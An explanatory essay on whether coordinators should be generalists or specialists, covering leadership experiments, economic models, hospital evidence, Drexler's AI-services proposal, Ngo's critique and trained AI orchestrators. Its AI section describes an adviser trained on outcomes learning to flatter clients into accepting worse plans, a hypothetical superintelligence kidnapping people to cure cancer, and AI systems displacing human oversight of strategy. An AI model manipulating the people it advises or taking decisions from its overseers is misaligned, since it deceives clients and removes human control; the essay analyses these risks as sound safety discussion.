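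Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for leaders one standard deviation below average. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a leader one standard deviation better raised performance by about 0.55 standard deviations, after adjusting for the leaders' own skill at such puzzles, fluid intelligence and typing speed. This is more than twice the effect in the earlier experiment, probably because all the information had to pass through the leader, who also gave the answer alone. How much a coordinator matters therefore depends partly on how the team is organized.

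People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error in both tests. Adjusting for the leaders' own skills lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. So most of what made someone good at leading people in this task also worked with AI agents, which have no careers and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings.

Fluid intelligence, economic decision-making skill and skill at recognizing emotions predicted a leader's success with both kinds of team, while age, sex, ethnicity and education did not. The best predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well she solved similar puzzles alone with all the clues in front of her, because collecting evidence helps little if she can't combine it.

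Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but they did not write significantly more. Positive language was associated with better results in human teams, but the association was weaker and less certain in AI teams.

Emotional skill had made no difference to the lottery managers in the earlier experiment. In the later one, its correlation with success was 0.45 for human teams and 0.37 for AI teams. The later experiment used a better test of emotional skill, and its task depended much more on conversation. But the test asks people to recognize emotions in pictures of faces, and the AI followers had no faces, so it must also measure something else that helps, perhaps careful attention or skill with words. The correlation with success in AI teams was still 0.24 after the researchers controlled for intelligence, so intelligence does not fully explain it.

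The experiment tests how well people draw out and combine information, which is only part of coordinating specialists. The followers had different clues but not different expertise, and the three AI followers were copies of the same model. Leaders didn't have to judge the quality of an expert's work or decide which expert to believe when two disagreed.

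## When do specialists lead better than a generalist?

A leader who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe may do best if she is an expert herself. But becoming one takes time she could have spent learning about the other fields she has to coordinate. Two economic models of this trade-off seem to reach opposite conclusions. Ferreira and Sah (2012), in *Who gets to the top?*, find that a leader should have broader expertise if the organization is more complex or less predictable, or if communication improves. Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, find that firms should prefer specialized managers in complex environments and generalists in simpler ones.

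### A leader who relies on reports

An early draft, Ferreira and Sah's *Generalists versus Specialists in Organizations* (2001), sets out a simple version of their model. A company must decide whether to go ahead with a project that involves several activities, such as design, production and sales. Each activity will add an unknown amount to the project's value, and the company has a specialist in each who finds out exactly how much. Specialists can't understand reports about activities outside their own field, while a generalist can understand reports about all of them, but only roughly.

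A specialist in charge therefore knows one amount exactly and has to assume an average value for the others, while a generalist in charge has a rough idea of every amount. The generalist makes better decisions on average if

*n* > 1 + *v*/*σ*²

Here *n* is the number of activities, *v* is the variance of the noise in the reports as the generalist understands them, and *σ*² is the variance of each activity, which measures how unpredictable it is. If *v* is three times *σ*², the generalist ties with the specialist at four activities and does better with five or more. If *σ*² then doubles and *v* stays the same, the generalist does better with as few as three, because assuming an average value is now a worse guess.

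The noise also depends on how many fields the leader covers. The more she covers, the less she knows about each and the more she misunderstands. The table uses a noise formula from one of the draft's examples, with *σ*² = 1. The last column measures how much useful information the leader gets, where exact knowledge of one activity counts as 1.

| Fields the leader knows | Noise in each report | Useful information |
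|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 7.72 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, the best leader knows three fields, even if the company has forty activities. A leader who knows six does worse than a specialist.

Middle managers can raise this limit on how broad a leader can usefully be. Suppose specialists report to managers who know two fields, those managers report to others who know three, and they in turn report to a leader who knows four. Each step adds only a little noise, and the leader ends up with 3.6 units of information instead of 2. This works because the noise in this example grows faster than the gap in knowledge between the two people communicating.

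### A leader who has to be understood

Dessein and Santos leave out the reports. Their manager has to understand the business herself and then get everyone else to act on what she has decided. There are two tasks, say marketing and operations. In each, something happens that the firm could respond to, such as the arrival of a new group of customers or a cheaper way to make the product. The size of this event is *θ* (theta), the strategy that the manager chooses in response is *a*, and what an employee actually does is *s*. For each task, the firm earns

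*θ*² − (*a* − *θ*)² − *β* × average of (*a* − *s*)²

and its profit is the sum for the two tasks. The first term is what a perfect response would earn. The second is the loss if the strategy doesn't fit the event. The third is the loss if employees don't do what the strategy requires, and *β* is how much this matters. Dessein and Santos call a good fit with events external alignment and a good fit between strategy and staff internal alignment. If everybody keeps to standard practice, *a* and *s* are both zero and so is profit.

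Suppose *β* is 5 and the marketing event has a size of 10. If the manager devotes all her communication to marketing, three-quarters of the employees understand the new strategy and the rest keep to standard practice. A full response would then lose money, because the confusion costs 125 and a perfect response earns only 100. Her best choice is a more cautious strategy of 4.4, which earns 44. If she communicates nothing about marketing, her best strategy is 1.7, which earns 17.

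Now suppose that operations also faces an event of size 10. If she communicates about only one task, the firm earns 44 + 17 = 61. If she divides her communication equally, half of the employees understand each strategy, and the firm earns 29 + 29 = 57 (each amount is rounded). So even when both tasks matter equally, the firm earns more if she explains one strategy well and changes little in the other task.

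The manager doesn't observe the events exactly. The share of the uncertainty about a task that she can remove is

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*λ*(*T* + *t*))

where *T* is her expertise in the task, *t* is the attention she gives it, and *λ* is how easy the environment is to learn about. (This is a third use of *λ*, unrelated to the earlier two.) Her attention is limited, so more for marketing means less for operations. Dessein and Santos define complexity as 1/*λ*, so an environment is complex if it takes a lot of expertise or attention to understand.

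Someone who knows little about a task will usually guess that nothing unusual is happening there. A marketing expert therefore tends to see larger opportunities in marketing and to communicate about marketing. What she learns about operations will then be of little use, so in a complex environment she should focus her limited attention on marketing too. Even a generalist should concentrate on one task, although it doesn't matter which. If employees needed no coordinating, the marketing expert should instead study operations, where she has more to learn.

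The same reasoning applies to a board choosing a manager. Suppose one candidate has all her expertise in marketing and another has the same total, split equally between the two tasks. The table uses the numbers above, sets total expertise (including attention) at 1, and assumes events have a typical size (standard deviation) of 10.

| Ease of learning, *λ* | Specialist removes, in one task | Generalist removes, in each task | Profit with the specialist | Profit with the generalist |
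|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 10% | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.515 | 40% | 23% | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 42.2 | 61.2 |

The specialist is better when *λ* is below about 0.515, the break-even point that Dessein and Santos report. In a very complex environment, each bit of expertise removes about as much uncertainty as the last, so the two candidates have nearly the same total knowledge. The specialist uses all of hers on the task she communicates about, while on average about 18 percent of the generalist's turns out to be about the other task, where it is worth less than half as much. In a simpler environment, the specialist soon has little left to learn about marketing, while the generalist is still learning quickly about both tasks.

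The specialist's advantage is small, though. In this example, profit with her is at most 13 percent higher than with the generalist, however complex the environment. Changing the importance and quality of communication can raise that maximum to only about 22 percent. The generalist's advantage can reach 77 percent. A board that cannot tell how complex its environment is might therefore do better to choose the generalist.

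Dessein and Santos expect specialized managers at start-ups and technology companies, and generalists in mature industries. Their prediction for start-ups conflicts with Lazear's theory that founders need balanced skills. The theories differ on what happens to the work a leader is bad at. Lazear assumes that the leader's weakest skill limits everything the firm produces, while Dessein and Santos assume that the firm handles the neglected task by standard practice and only misses an opportunity. A new company may have no standard practice to follow, so Lazear's assumption seems more accurate for start-ups.

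### How much do the models disagree?

The two models give different advice partly because "complex" means something different in each. In the 2001 draft, the closest thing to complexity is the number of activities whose results the leader has to add up. How hard an activity is to understand doesn't matter, because its specialist always understands it perfectly. In Dessein and Santos's model, complexity is how hard a task is to understand, and there are always two tasks. The table shows how the leader's ideal breadth responds to several changes.

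| Change | Ferreira and Sah | Dessein and Santos |
|---|---|---|
| More activities to coordinate | Broader, up to a point | Not in the model |
| Each activity is harder to understand | Not in the model | Narrower |
| Events are larger, but no harder to understand | Broader | No effect |
| The leader understands her staff's reports better | Broader | Not in the model |
| The staff understand the leader's strategy better | Not in the model | Narrower at first, then broader |

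The models' results on communication also seem to conflict, because they concern messages that go in opposite directions. If 90 percent of employees can understand a strategy instead of 75 percent, the break-even value of *λ* in the example rises from 0.52 to 0.64, so the specialist is the better choice in more environments. But once communication is good enough for the manager to explain both strategies well, she no longer has to choose between them, and the advantage of specializing disappears.

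The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to. A retail chain with forty simple product lines should have a generalist in charge under both models, and a biotechnology company with two very hard problems might do better with a specialist. The models still disagree about a company with many activities that are all hard to understand. If its specialists can explain their work to the leader, she should be a generalist. If she has to understand the work herself, she can probably understand only a small part of it.

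We have little direct evidence on which model fits real firms better. In *Specialists and Generalists in Adaptive Organizations*, Takahashi (2025) studied the job histories of employees at a large Japanese trading company. Three of its business areas, including metals and chemicals, mostly trade commodities, and managers in chemicals emphasized product knowledge. The other four mostly invest in other businesses, and managers in one of these emphasized frequent meetings to share information. Employees in the trading areas had more specialized careers. Among the investing areas, generalists were more common in those whose industries' share prices react more strongly to the stock market.

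This fits Ferreira and Sah's claim about unpredictability, but the second comparison covers only four business areas of one company, and most of the employees were not leaders. Takahashi also cites studies in which volatile product prices gave specialists a productivity advantage. Lazear predicts that the most able leaders will work in the least predictable industries, where good decisions are worth the most, but this concerns their ability rather than their breadth.

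### Should doctors run hospitals?

Hospitals are a good place to look for the benefits of expert leadership, because it is easy to tell whether the chief executive is an expert in the main work. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up who ran the top 100 hospitals in each of three specialties in a 2009 magazine ranking of American hospitals. Doctors ran 51 of the top 100 for cancer, 34 for digestive disorders and 37 for heart disease. Nationally, doctors ran only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals.

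Within each list, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others on a 100-point quality scale. For cancer, they averaged 31.6, while the others averaged 23.6. The gap is large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors also ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's honor roll, which listed hospitals that did well in at least six specialties.

The scores of the doctor-led cancer hospitals varied about four times as much as those of the others, so a group of very high scorers probably accounts for much of the gap. Goodall found that the relation remained after leaving out hospitals that appeared on more than one list. But the quality scores depend partly on a survey of doctors' opinions, which may favor hospitals led by eminent doctors. Famous research hospitals may also prefer and attract such doctors. Goodall says the data can't show that doctors lead better,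 and adds in a later article that researchers can't assign chief executives to hospitals at random, as they would treatments in a medical trial.

A reform in Chile comes closer to an experiment, because public hospitals adopted it at different times. Before it, officials had wide discretion over who ran the hospitals, and in 2004 doctors held 99 percent of these jobs. The reform introduced open competition for the posts and raised their pay by about a quarter. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) compared hospitals that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet. In the three years after a hospital adopted the reform, its death rate fell by about 8 percent from an average of 2.6 percent, or about two fewer deaths for every thousand patients. They found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by admitting healthier people.

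The reform pushed out only doctors without management training. The share of chief executives who were non-doctors with management training rose by more than 20 percentage points, and the share who were doctors with management training rose by nearly 15. Most of the fall in deaths came from hospitals whose new chief executive had management training. Among these trained executives, Muñoz and Otero found no difference between doctors and non-doctors.

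Higher pay doesn't seem to have made the same people work harder. Hospitals that reappointed their existing chief executive under the new system didn't improve, and a later pay rise for doctors alone had no visible effect. But management training may not have caused the improvement either because, as Muñoz and Otero acknowledge, better managers may be more likely to study management.

The Chilean results are better evidence than the American ranking because they come from following hospitals through a change of leadership. They suggest that knowing medicine isn't enough to run a hospital well and may not be necessary. But they don't show that a hospital needs a generalist, since someone who has studied only management may also have a narrow education. The results fit better with the idea that coordinating is a separate skill, which people can have with or without a medical degree.

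American hospitals run by doctors could still do better for the reasons Goodall suggests. An expert may understand the organization's main work intuitively, and her reputation may make other experts more willing to follow her or to join the organization. The second advantage comes from authority rather than knowledge, so a doctor might keep it even after forgetting most of her medicine.

### Researchers, basketball stars and General Electric

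Goodall has found similar patterns elsewhere. British universities did better in later national research assessments if their leaders had been more widely cited researchers. With the economists Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she also found that American professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players. Wins are a more objective measure than a magazine ranking, but selection is still a problem, because a university or team that is already improving may find it easier to hire a star.

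Other research suggests that generalists are more likely to go into university administration. Foss (2009), in *Jack of All Trades and Master of . . . Administration?*, describes a study by John McDowell, Larry Singell and Mark Stater that argues this from academics' training, careers and research records. The two findings are compatible because this one is about who takes the job, not who does it well, and as with founders, these may be different people.

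A leader can also be an expert in a particular company rather than a profession. For the 1982 book *The General Managers*, John Kotter followed 15 successful executives at nine American companies. Although they were called general managers, most had spent their careers in one industry and often in one firm. They relied on detailed knowledge of the business and on relationships with hundreds of people in and around it. Kotter studied only successful managers, so the book can't show that this knowledge caused their success. It does show how a manager can coordinate many functions without the kind of breadth that would help her in another industry.

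Executives who change companies provide a better test of how much their skills depend on where they work. In *Are Leaders Portable?*, Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 executives who left General Electric between 1989 and 2001 to lead other companies. General Electric moved its managers between very different businesses, so these executives would tend to score high on the index that Custódio and colleagues linked to higher pay. Investors expected a lot from them, and in 17 of the 20 cases the new company's share price rose when it announced the appointment.

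When an executive had experience with the kind of strategy the new company needed, such as cutting costs or growing fast, the company's shares beat expectations by about 14 percent a year, but when the executive lacked that experience, they fell short by about 40 percent a year. Executives also did better in industries similar to the ones they knew.

Twenty cases is a small sample, and the researchers judged the fit themselves, so knowing how each case turned out may have influenced them. The gap of more than 50 percentage points a year is too large to be the effect of fit alone, and some of these companies were probably in trouble anyway. Still, these executives had as good a general training as any company offered, and it did not work equally well everywhere, which suggests that even a generalist brings a particular set of skills.

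### Can a team replace a generalist?

A specialist who lacks a skill can look for a partner who has it. In Lazear's example, the person with skills of 800 and 400 was better off in a job. Suppose he meets someone with skills of 400 and 800. Together they have 800 in both skills, so their firm earns 1.5 × 800 = 1,200. Split between them, that is 600 each, still less than the 800 each could earn in a job. Founding a firm would pay only if the multiplier were above 2 instead of 1.5, the same threshold each faced alone.

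Complementary skills alone therefore don't make a founding team worthwhile in this model. The partnership pays if two founders can also run a larger firm than one could, because they have twice as much time. Here, the firm would have to earn at least a third more. A partner who takes half of the income is also more expensive than the adviser discussed earlier, whom the founder would have hired for anything under 400.

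Teams do not clearly do better in practice. Jason Greenberg and Ethan Mollick's *Sole Survivors* compared businesses that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Businesses with a single founder survived longer than those with a team. Solo founders' businesses also earned more than those with two founders, and about as much as those with larger teams. But people who found a firm alone may do so because they have balanced skills and don't need a partner, so this doesn't show that a specialist would be better off alone. Businesses that start on Kickstarter are also often small, and a company that needs a chemist and a factory manager from the beginning may have to start with a team.

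Based on Takahashi's model, a team may do best with both generalists and specialists. The model has two colleagues of equal rank, each with a task. Specialists respond better to events in their own market, while generalists are better at fitting their work to a colleague's but cost more to train. Under some conditions, the best pair is one of each, because the generalist can do enough of the coordinating to let the other specialize.

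Large companies commonly bring many kinds of expertise to the top by putting the heads of finance, marketing, technology and other functions on the executive team. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, Maria Guadalupe, Hongyi Li and Julie Wulf found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive of a large American company rose from about five in the mid-1980s to about ten in the mid-2000s. About three-quarters of the new positions went to heads of functions rather than of whole business units.

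This could mean that chief executives need less breadth than they used to, because someone on the executive team knows each field. They could equally need more, because a business-unit head settles conflicts between marketing and production before they reach the chief executive, and a marketing chief doesn't. We can't tell which is right from the number of functional heads. The answer depends on whether those heads can resolve their disagreements without the chief executive and, if they can't, whether she can tell who is right.

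Some companies divide the top job, so that the chief executive sets the strategy and a chief operating officer carries it out. A chief executive who knows little about operations can then leave them to someone who knows them well. In *CEOs Who Have COOs*, Donald Hambrick and Albert Cannella found that companies with this arrangement tended to perform worse than those without it. That may be because weaker chief executives are more likely to need the help. But the split itself also causes a problem, because when a plan fails, the chief executive can blame its execution, the operating chief can blame the plan, and the board may not know enough to tell who is right.

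### What a team can miss

Dessein and Santos's formula can show what a company loses if its specialists can't compare their problems. Suppose marketing faces an event of size 10 and operations one of size 2, and each department's head understands her own event perfectly. The company earns 45 if it communicates only about marketing, 30 if the two heads compromise and divide the communication equally, and 18 if it communicates only about operations. So it could lose a third or more of its profit even though both heads are experts. To avoid this, somebody has to know that the marketing problem is the bigger one, which takes much less knowledge than solving it.

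In a similar case in the 2001 draft, a generalist sometimes does best to let a specialist decide. There are two activities whose unpredictability changes over time, and each report the generalist hears contains noise with a variance of 1. When one activity has a variance of 10 and the other 1.2, the specialist in the first has 10 units of useful information and the generalist has 9.7, so the specialist should decide. When both have a variance of 10, the generalist has 18.2 units and either specialist still has only 10, so the generalist should decide.

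The generalist should keep the right to choose who decides, because only she can see how unpredictable both activities are. A specialist with this right wouldn't know when the other activity had become important, so she might keep making the decisions herself with little more than half the information the generalist would have had.

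## What do the AI-services proposal and its critics say about the top role?

Drexler thinks that AI services can supply the overview of many fields that a coordinator needs, while people keep the final decision. His critics doubt that people would keep it for long, or that developers could split coordination into services.

When Drexler published his report in 2019, most writers on very capable AI imagined a single agent that plans and acts to reach its own goals. He thought they were generalizing too much from people and animals, whose intelligence always comes with drives such as self-preservation.

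### General intelligence as a growing set of services

In Drexler's model, a system of services can eventually do anything a general agent could, because it builds a new service whenever no existing one fits a task. Developers already automate parts of their own research, and he expects them to automate the rest step by step. The services would then include interpreting a client's request, suggesting a system to meet it, building and testing that system, and monitoring it in use. A client could also order an agent, but the other services wouldn't need one.

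In Drexler's proposal, some AI services would coordinate others, and he doesn't think the coordinators need to be anything like minds. One of his examples is a 2017 translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component picks a few of them to process each fragment of a sentence. The experts developed their specialties during training without anyone assigning them, and the design increased the model's capacity up to a thousandfold. The managing component coordinates the experts without having goals of its own, but it only routes pieces of one familiar kind of work. It never has to divide up a new kind of project or work out what a client wants.

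Drexler suggests a similar method for finding the right service. A computer can describe each task and service by a list of numbers, with similar ones getting similar lists, and then choose the service whose list is closest to the task's. In an invented example, the three numbers in each list stand for language, images and chemistry, and the task of reading a handwritten Spanish lab notebook is (2, 2, 1). On a common measure of closeness, where 1 is a perfect match, a handwriting reader at (1, 1, 0) scores 0.94, a translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.67, and a program that predicts the properties of molecules, at (0, 0, 1), scores 0.33.

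Real systems use much longer lists, and Drexler cites one that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If no service matches the task closely enough, the task goes to a service that develops new ones. A coordinator could find specialists this way without knowing their fields, as long as a close match predicts good work. But something still has to work out that the notebook needs the handwriting reader first and the translator second.

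### Plans and advice as bounded tasks

Planning looks more like work for an agent, because a plan is about changing the world. Drexler answers with the example of engineering design. One service talks with the client and turns her wishes into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into exact specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Further services screen the best designs before anyone builds them. Each service finishes when it hands over its result, and none has the job of making sure that a design gets built.

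An adviser could still try to manipulate its clients if its developers had trained it to bring about good results. Suppose the best plan would save a company $10 million, but the manager accepts it only half the time when the adviser describes it honestly. A worse plan would save $8 million, and the manager accepts it 90% of the time when the adviser gives a flattering description. The honest approach would save $5 million on average and the flattering one $7.2 million, so training would favor flattery.

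Drexler's remedy is to score advice only by what would happen if the client followed it. The honest plan then wins by 10 to 8, and an adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. In practice, though, developers would see real results only for the plans that clients accepted, and would have to estimate the rest. Drexler also admits that competition may favor the most appealing advisers over the most useful ones, much as news stories can spread whether or not they are true.

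### A cancer treatment, step by step

Drexler's largest example is medical research. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody has a good reason to treat curing cancer as one task for one system.

In his scheme, a project might begin with several services that propose treatments and others that look for flaws in the proposals. A resource-allocation service compares the proposals' technical merits, costs and likely effects on patients, and people decide which ones to fund. Some services then model the biology and others run experiments, while a project-management service coordinates the work. Regulators must approve any trial on patients, and AI tools can direct their limited attention to the riskiest parts of the plan. Finally, doctors and patients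 decide whether to use the treatment. None of the services has the goal of curing cancer by any means necessary, so none has a reason to kidnap people.

This is convincing up to a point, because medical research already works much like this and the law already requires human oversight. It is less convincing about the top role. Drexler treats project management and resource allocation as two more services and says little about how they would work. If the leading drug fails in the fourth year, for example, someone has to notice that a result the team set aside in the second year has become important.

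### Could services coordinate an unfamiliar project?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months, raised this problem in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argues that combining services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. An "overseer" that carries out and monitors complex plans would also have to keep working for as long as the plans last, so it would be hard to put a time limit on its task. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them.

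Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services. He doubts that these services could compete with a unified system, because many tasks don't divide cleanly. His example is writing his own comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of the ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another did the writing.

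Small losses of this kind can add up. If each handoff between services preserves 98 percent of the information the next one needs, 20 handoffs in a row preserve only about 67 percent. A single system would avoid most of that loss, but separate services would not have those 20 chances to catch its mistakes. Which effect is larger probably depends on the project.

Ngo accepts that a unified system might have many parts, but he objects to requiring people to understand what each part does and how the parts connect, because developers who leave this to training will probably build better systems. He also expects many services to need the same mental skills, which would make it cheaper to build one system with all of them.

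Ngo returned to the top role in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which distinguishes systems that do many tasks well because developers optimized them for each one from systems that can take on new tasks with little or no specific training. He thinks the first approach will work for many tasks, but not for the chief executive's job. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and gives speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals, the government and much else. Developers can't realistically simulate all of this, and there have been far too few chief executives for a system to learn the job from their records alone. Ngo therefore expects systems that generalize from other tasks to be the first to do it well.

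The economic evidence makes the shortage of data look even worse, because Custódio and colleagues could not detect an effect of breadth on profits even with thousands of chief executives to compare. A system that had to learn from the same results would struggle to tell good decisions from lucky ones.

Ngo's argument is a strong reason to think the top role needs a system that can generalize, but it doesn't show that the system needs lasting goals. For example, a company's board could ask a general model for a strategy, and the model's work could end when it delivered one.

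### Would people keep the big decisions?

Drexler expects competition to push people to hand AI systems decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He sees little such pressure on strategy, because quality matters more than speed there and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders in a hurry could choose from a short list by instinct, or approve emergency responses in advance, as American nuclear planners have done for decades. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful takes it away.

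Ngo replies that a chief executive has nothing left to do if she can't improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it. Companies would then save time and money by removing her. The separate systems would merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats people discuss.

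Who is right depends partly on what human review costs and what it prevents. Suppose review delays each decision at a cost of $100,000 and prevents a mistake in one decision out of a hundred. If a mistake about prices costs $1 million, review saves an average of $10,000 per decision, which is less than the delay costs, so the firm should drop it. If a mistake about a new factory costs $500 million, review saves an average of $5 million per decision. It would still cover the cost of the delay if it prevented only one mistake in 5,000 factory decisions.

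This supports Drexler's view of the highest decisions, but only while the reviewer catches bad plans more often than she rejects good ones. Otherwise the firm loses by keeping her, and it loses most when the stakes are highest. Leaders' wish to keep their authority does little to protect the human role either, because a new company could start without a human chief executive and compete with companies that have one.

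A reviewer who can't improve any plan may still be useful for saying what the company should aim for, since that depends on what its owners want. But the owners could state a goal once and leave everything else to an AI system, which is close to what Ngo fears.

### Drexler's revisions after large language models

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler reviewed his report. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but he acknowledged that a single general technology can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. He also thought people would probably build general agents, even though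 services had made them less valuable. The review skipped the section on strategic decisions, so it left his argument there unchanged.

His main new proposal was *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which divides large undertakings into roles:

| Part of the coordinator's job | Who does it in an open agency |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People, who give it to AI models as a prompt |
| Planning and dividing the work | Several models that propose different plans |
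| Judging the plans | Independent critics, who help people choose |
| Doing the work | Task-focused agents with budgets and schedules |
| Checking the results | Separate monitors, whose findings lead to revised plans |

Drexler intends the open-agency model for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be better at driving a car. He stresses that the proposal describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so the same very capable general AI model could fill every role. An open agency could therefore be like a company of brilliant generalists who each have a narrow job. In *Role Architectures* (2023), he adds that giving language models short, separate tasks helps keep them focused and predictable.

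Commenters on the open agency model doubted that it would be fast or cheap enough. One defender estimated that having many models check each other would multiply computing costs by 10 to 20, but thought this worthwhile wherever a company is accountable for its mistakes. A critic who worried that human decisions would be too slow withdrew the objection after learning that AI models of human preferences could do the judging. Using those models solves the speed problem but removes the human choice that Drexler relied on in 2019.

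The same critic pointed out that the parts of an open agency would be under pressure to seek larger budgets, even if each mostly did what people wanted. Departments in companies do this too, and someone above them usually has to say no. The budgets in Drexler's proposal limit what each agent can spend, but whoever sets them still has to judge which requests are reasonable.

### Which predictions came true?

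In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services instead of one inscrutable independent agent. The credit seems fair, although Ngo had also expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

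Drexler was wrong about where breadth would come from. In 2019, he found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for one system to generalize across all of human knowledge, but general language models soon did much of this. Ngo's 2019 guess about why services would come first has also held up poorly. He thought AI might, for instance, learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason generally. His 2020 argument has held up much better, because models that generalize now do many tasks they weren't specifically trained to do.

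But breadth did not come with lasting goals. In 2019, Ngo reported that many researchers expected general AI to come from training agents to act freely in simulated worlds, as people learn by acting in the real one. Language models instead acquired most of their broad knowledge from text. Drexler takes this as support for separating intelligence from goals, but he doesn't find it reassuring, since the same models can easily play an agent that wants to conquer the world. One general model can thus provide either a bounded service or the core of an agent, so building the agent takes less extra work than he had assumed.

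In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central. He adds that "agentic" products organize work on tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He is judging his own predictions here, and the last claim is the most debatable, because a product that starts with a bounded task can behave more like a general agent as users give it longer and vaguer assignments. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has left underexplored.

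The most important prediction about the top role is still unresolved. Companies still have human chief executives, as Drexler expected, but Ngo's prediction applies only once those executives can no longer improve on an AI system's advice.

### The remaining disagreement

Drexler and Ngo no longer disagree much about how broad the top system will be. Drexler expects the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models. He expects these services to become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", which would do what a general agent loyal to people would do. He thinks their goals would still be limited and spread over many parts, so their failures would be less severe and easier for people to correct.

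Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether people who keep AI systems' goals limited can stay competitive. Drexler thinks they can, by dividing the coordinator's job into bounded tasks and choosing between plans themselves. Ngo expects them to lose to rivals who give the whole job to one system that keeps working toward an open-ended goal.

Drexler's favorite evidence comes from human institutions. He points out that people reached the Moon although nobody understood the whole project and no unified agent controlled it. This is good evidence that a coordinator doesn't need to know everything. But everyone who worked on the Moon landing was a general agent who could notice problems outside their own assignment and care whether the mission succeeded, so the example can't show that services without lasting goals would do as well. A better test would give the same general model the same long project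 twice, once as a single continuous overseer and once divided into bounded roles, and compare the results and costs.

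## How well do AI systems coordinate other AI systems?

Drexler and Ngo made most of their arguments before anyone could test them. Developers have since trained AI models to coordinate other models, and several companies have let AI models run real businesses. The trained coordinators do well on questions with checkable answers, but most of the businesses have lost money.

### Teaching a small model to delegate

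A small model can learn to coordinate much stronger ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) began with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The largest model they tested from the same family has 235 billion. They gave the small model web search, a program for running code, and other models to call. Some of these models specialize in coding or mathematics, and others are general, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. For each question, the small model, called the orchestrator, reasons about what to do next, calls a tool or a model, and reads the reply. It can repeat this for up to 50 turns.

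The orchestrator gets a description of what each model on the list does well and badly, to help it judge its specialists. The researchers had another model write each description from the specialist's attempts at ten sample tasks.

Su and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Wrong answers score zero, while right answers score more if they were cheap and fast and used the tools that the user prefers. Suppose a user cares equally about accuracy and cost, and the orchestrator tries one question four times. Two attempts are wrong and score 0. The cheapest and most expensive attempts are both right and score 2 and 1, respectively. The average is 0.75, so training strongly reinforces the cheap success, slightly reinforces the expensive one, and discourages the failures. The available models and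 their prices changed from question to question, so the orchestrator could not just learn to use the same model every time.

The table gives percentage scores on three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many disciplines, FRAMES tests reasoning about facts, and τ²-Bench tests whether a model can use software functions correctly, for example to look up a flight. The cost is the average per question for the first two tests.

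| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search and code only | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 with search and code only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-8B coordinating, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 coordinating, untrained | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 coordinating, untrained | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
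| Qwen3-8B coordinating, trained | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The trained orchestrator scored slightly higher than GPT-5 working alone, at less than a third of the cost. Most of its score comes from the models it calls. Before any special training in coordination, the small model scored 4.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam by itself and 30.6 percent when it could call other models. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds.

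GPT-5 did much worse with other models to call than without them, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of itself. The untrained small model scored higher than GPT-5 as a coordinator because it mostly called GPT-5. This doesn't show that small models are better suited to the role, since GPT-5 would probably have improved with the same training.

The savings are more convincing than the higher scores. Su and colleagues' orchestrator scored 80.2 percent on τ²-Bench, which is lower than the 84.2 percent OpenAI reports for GPT-5, though Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenAI's result. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

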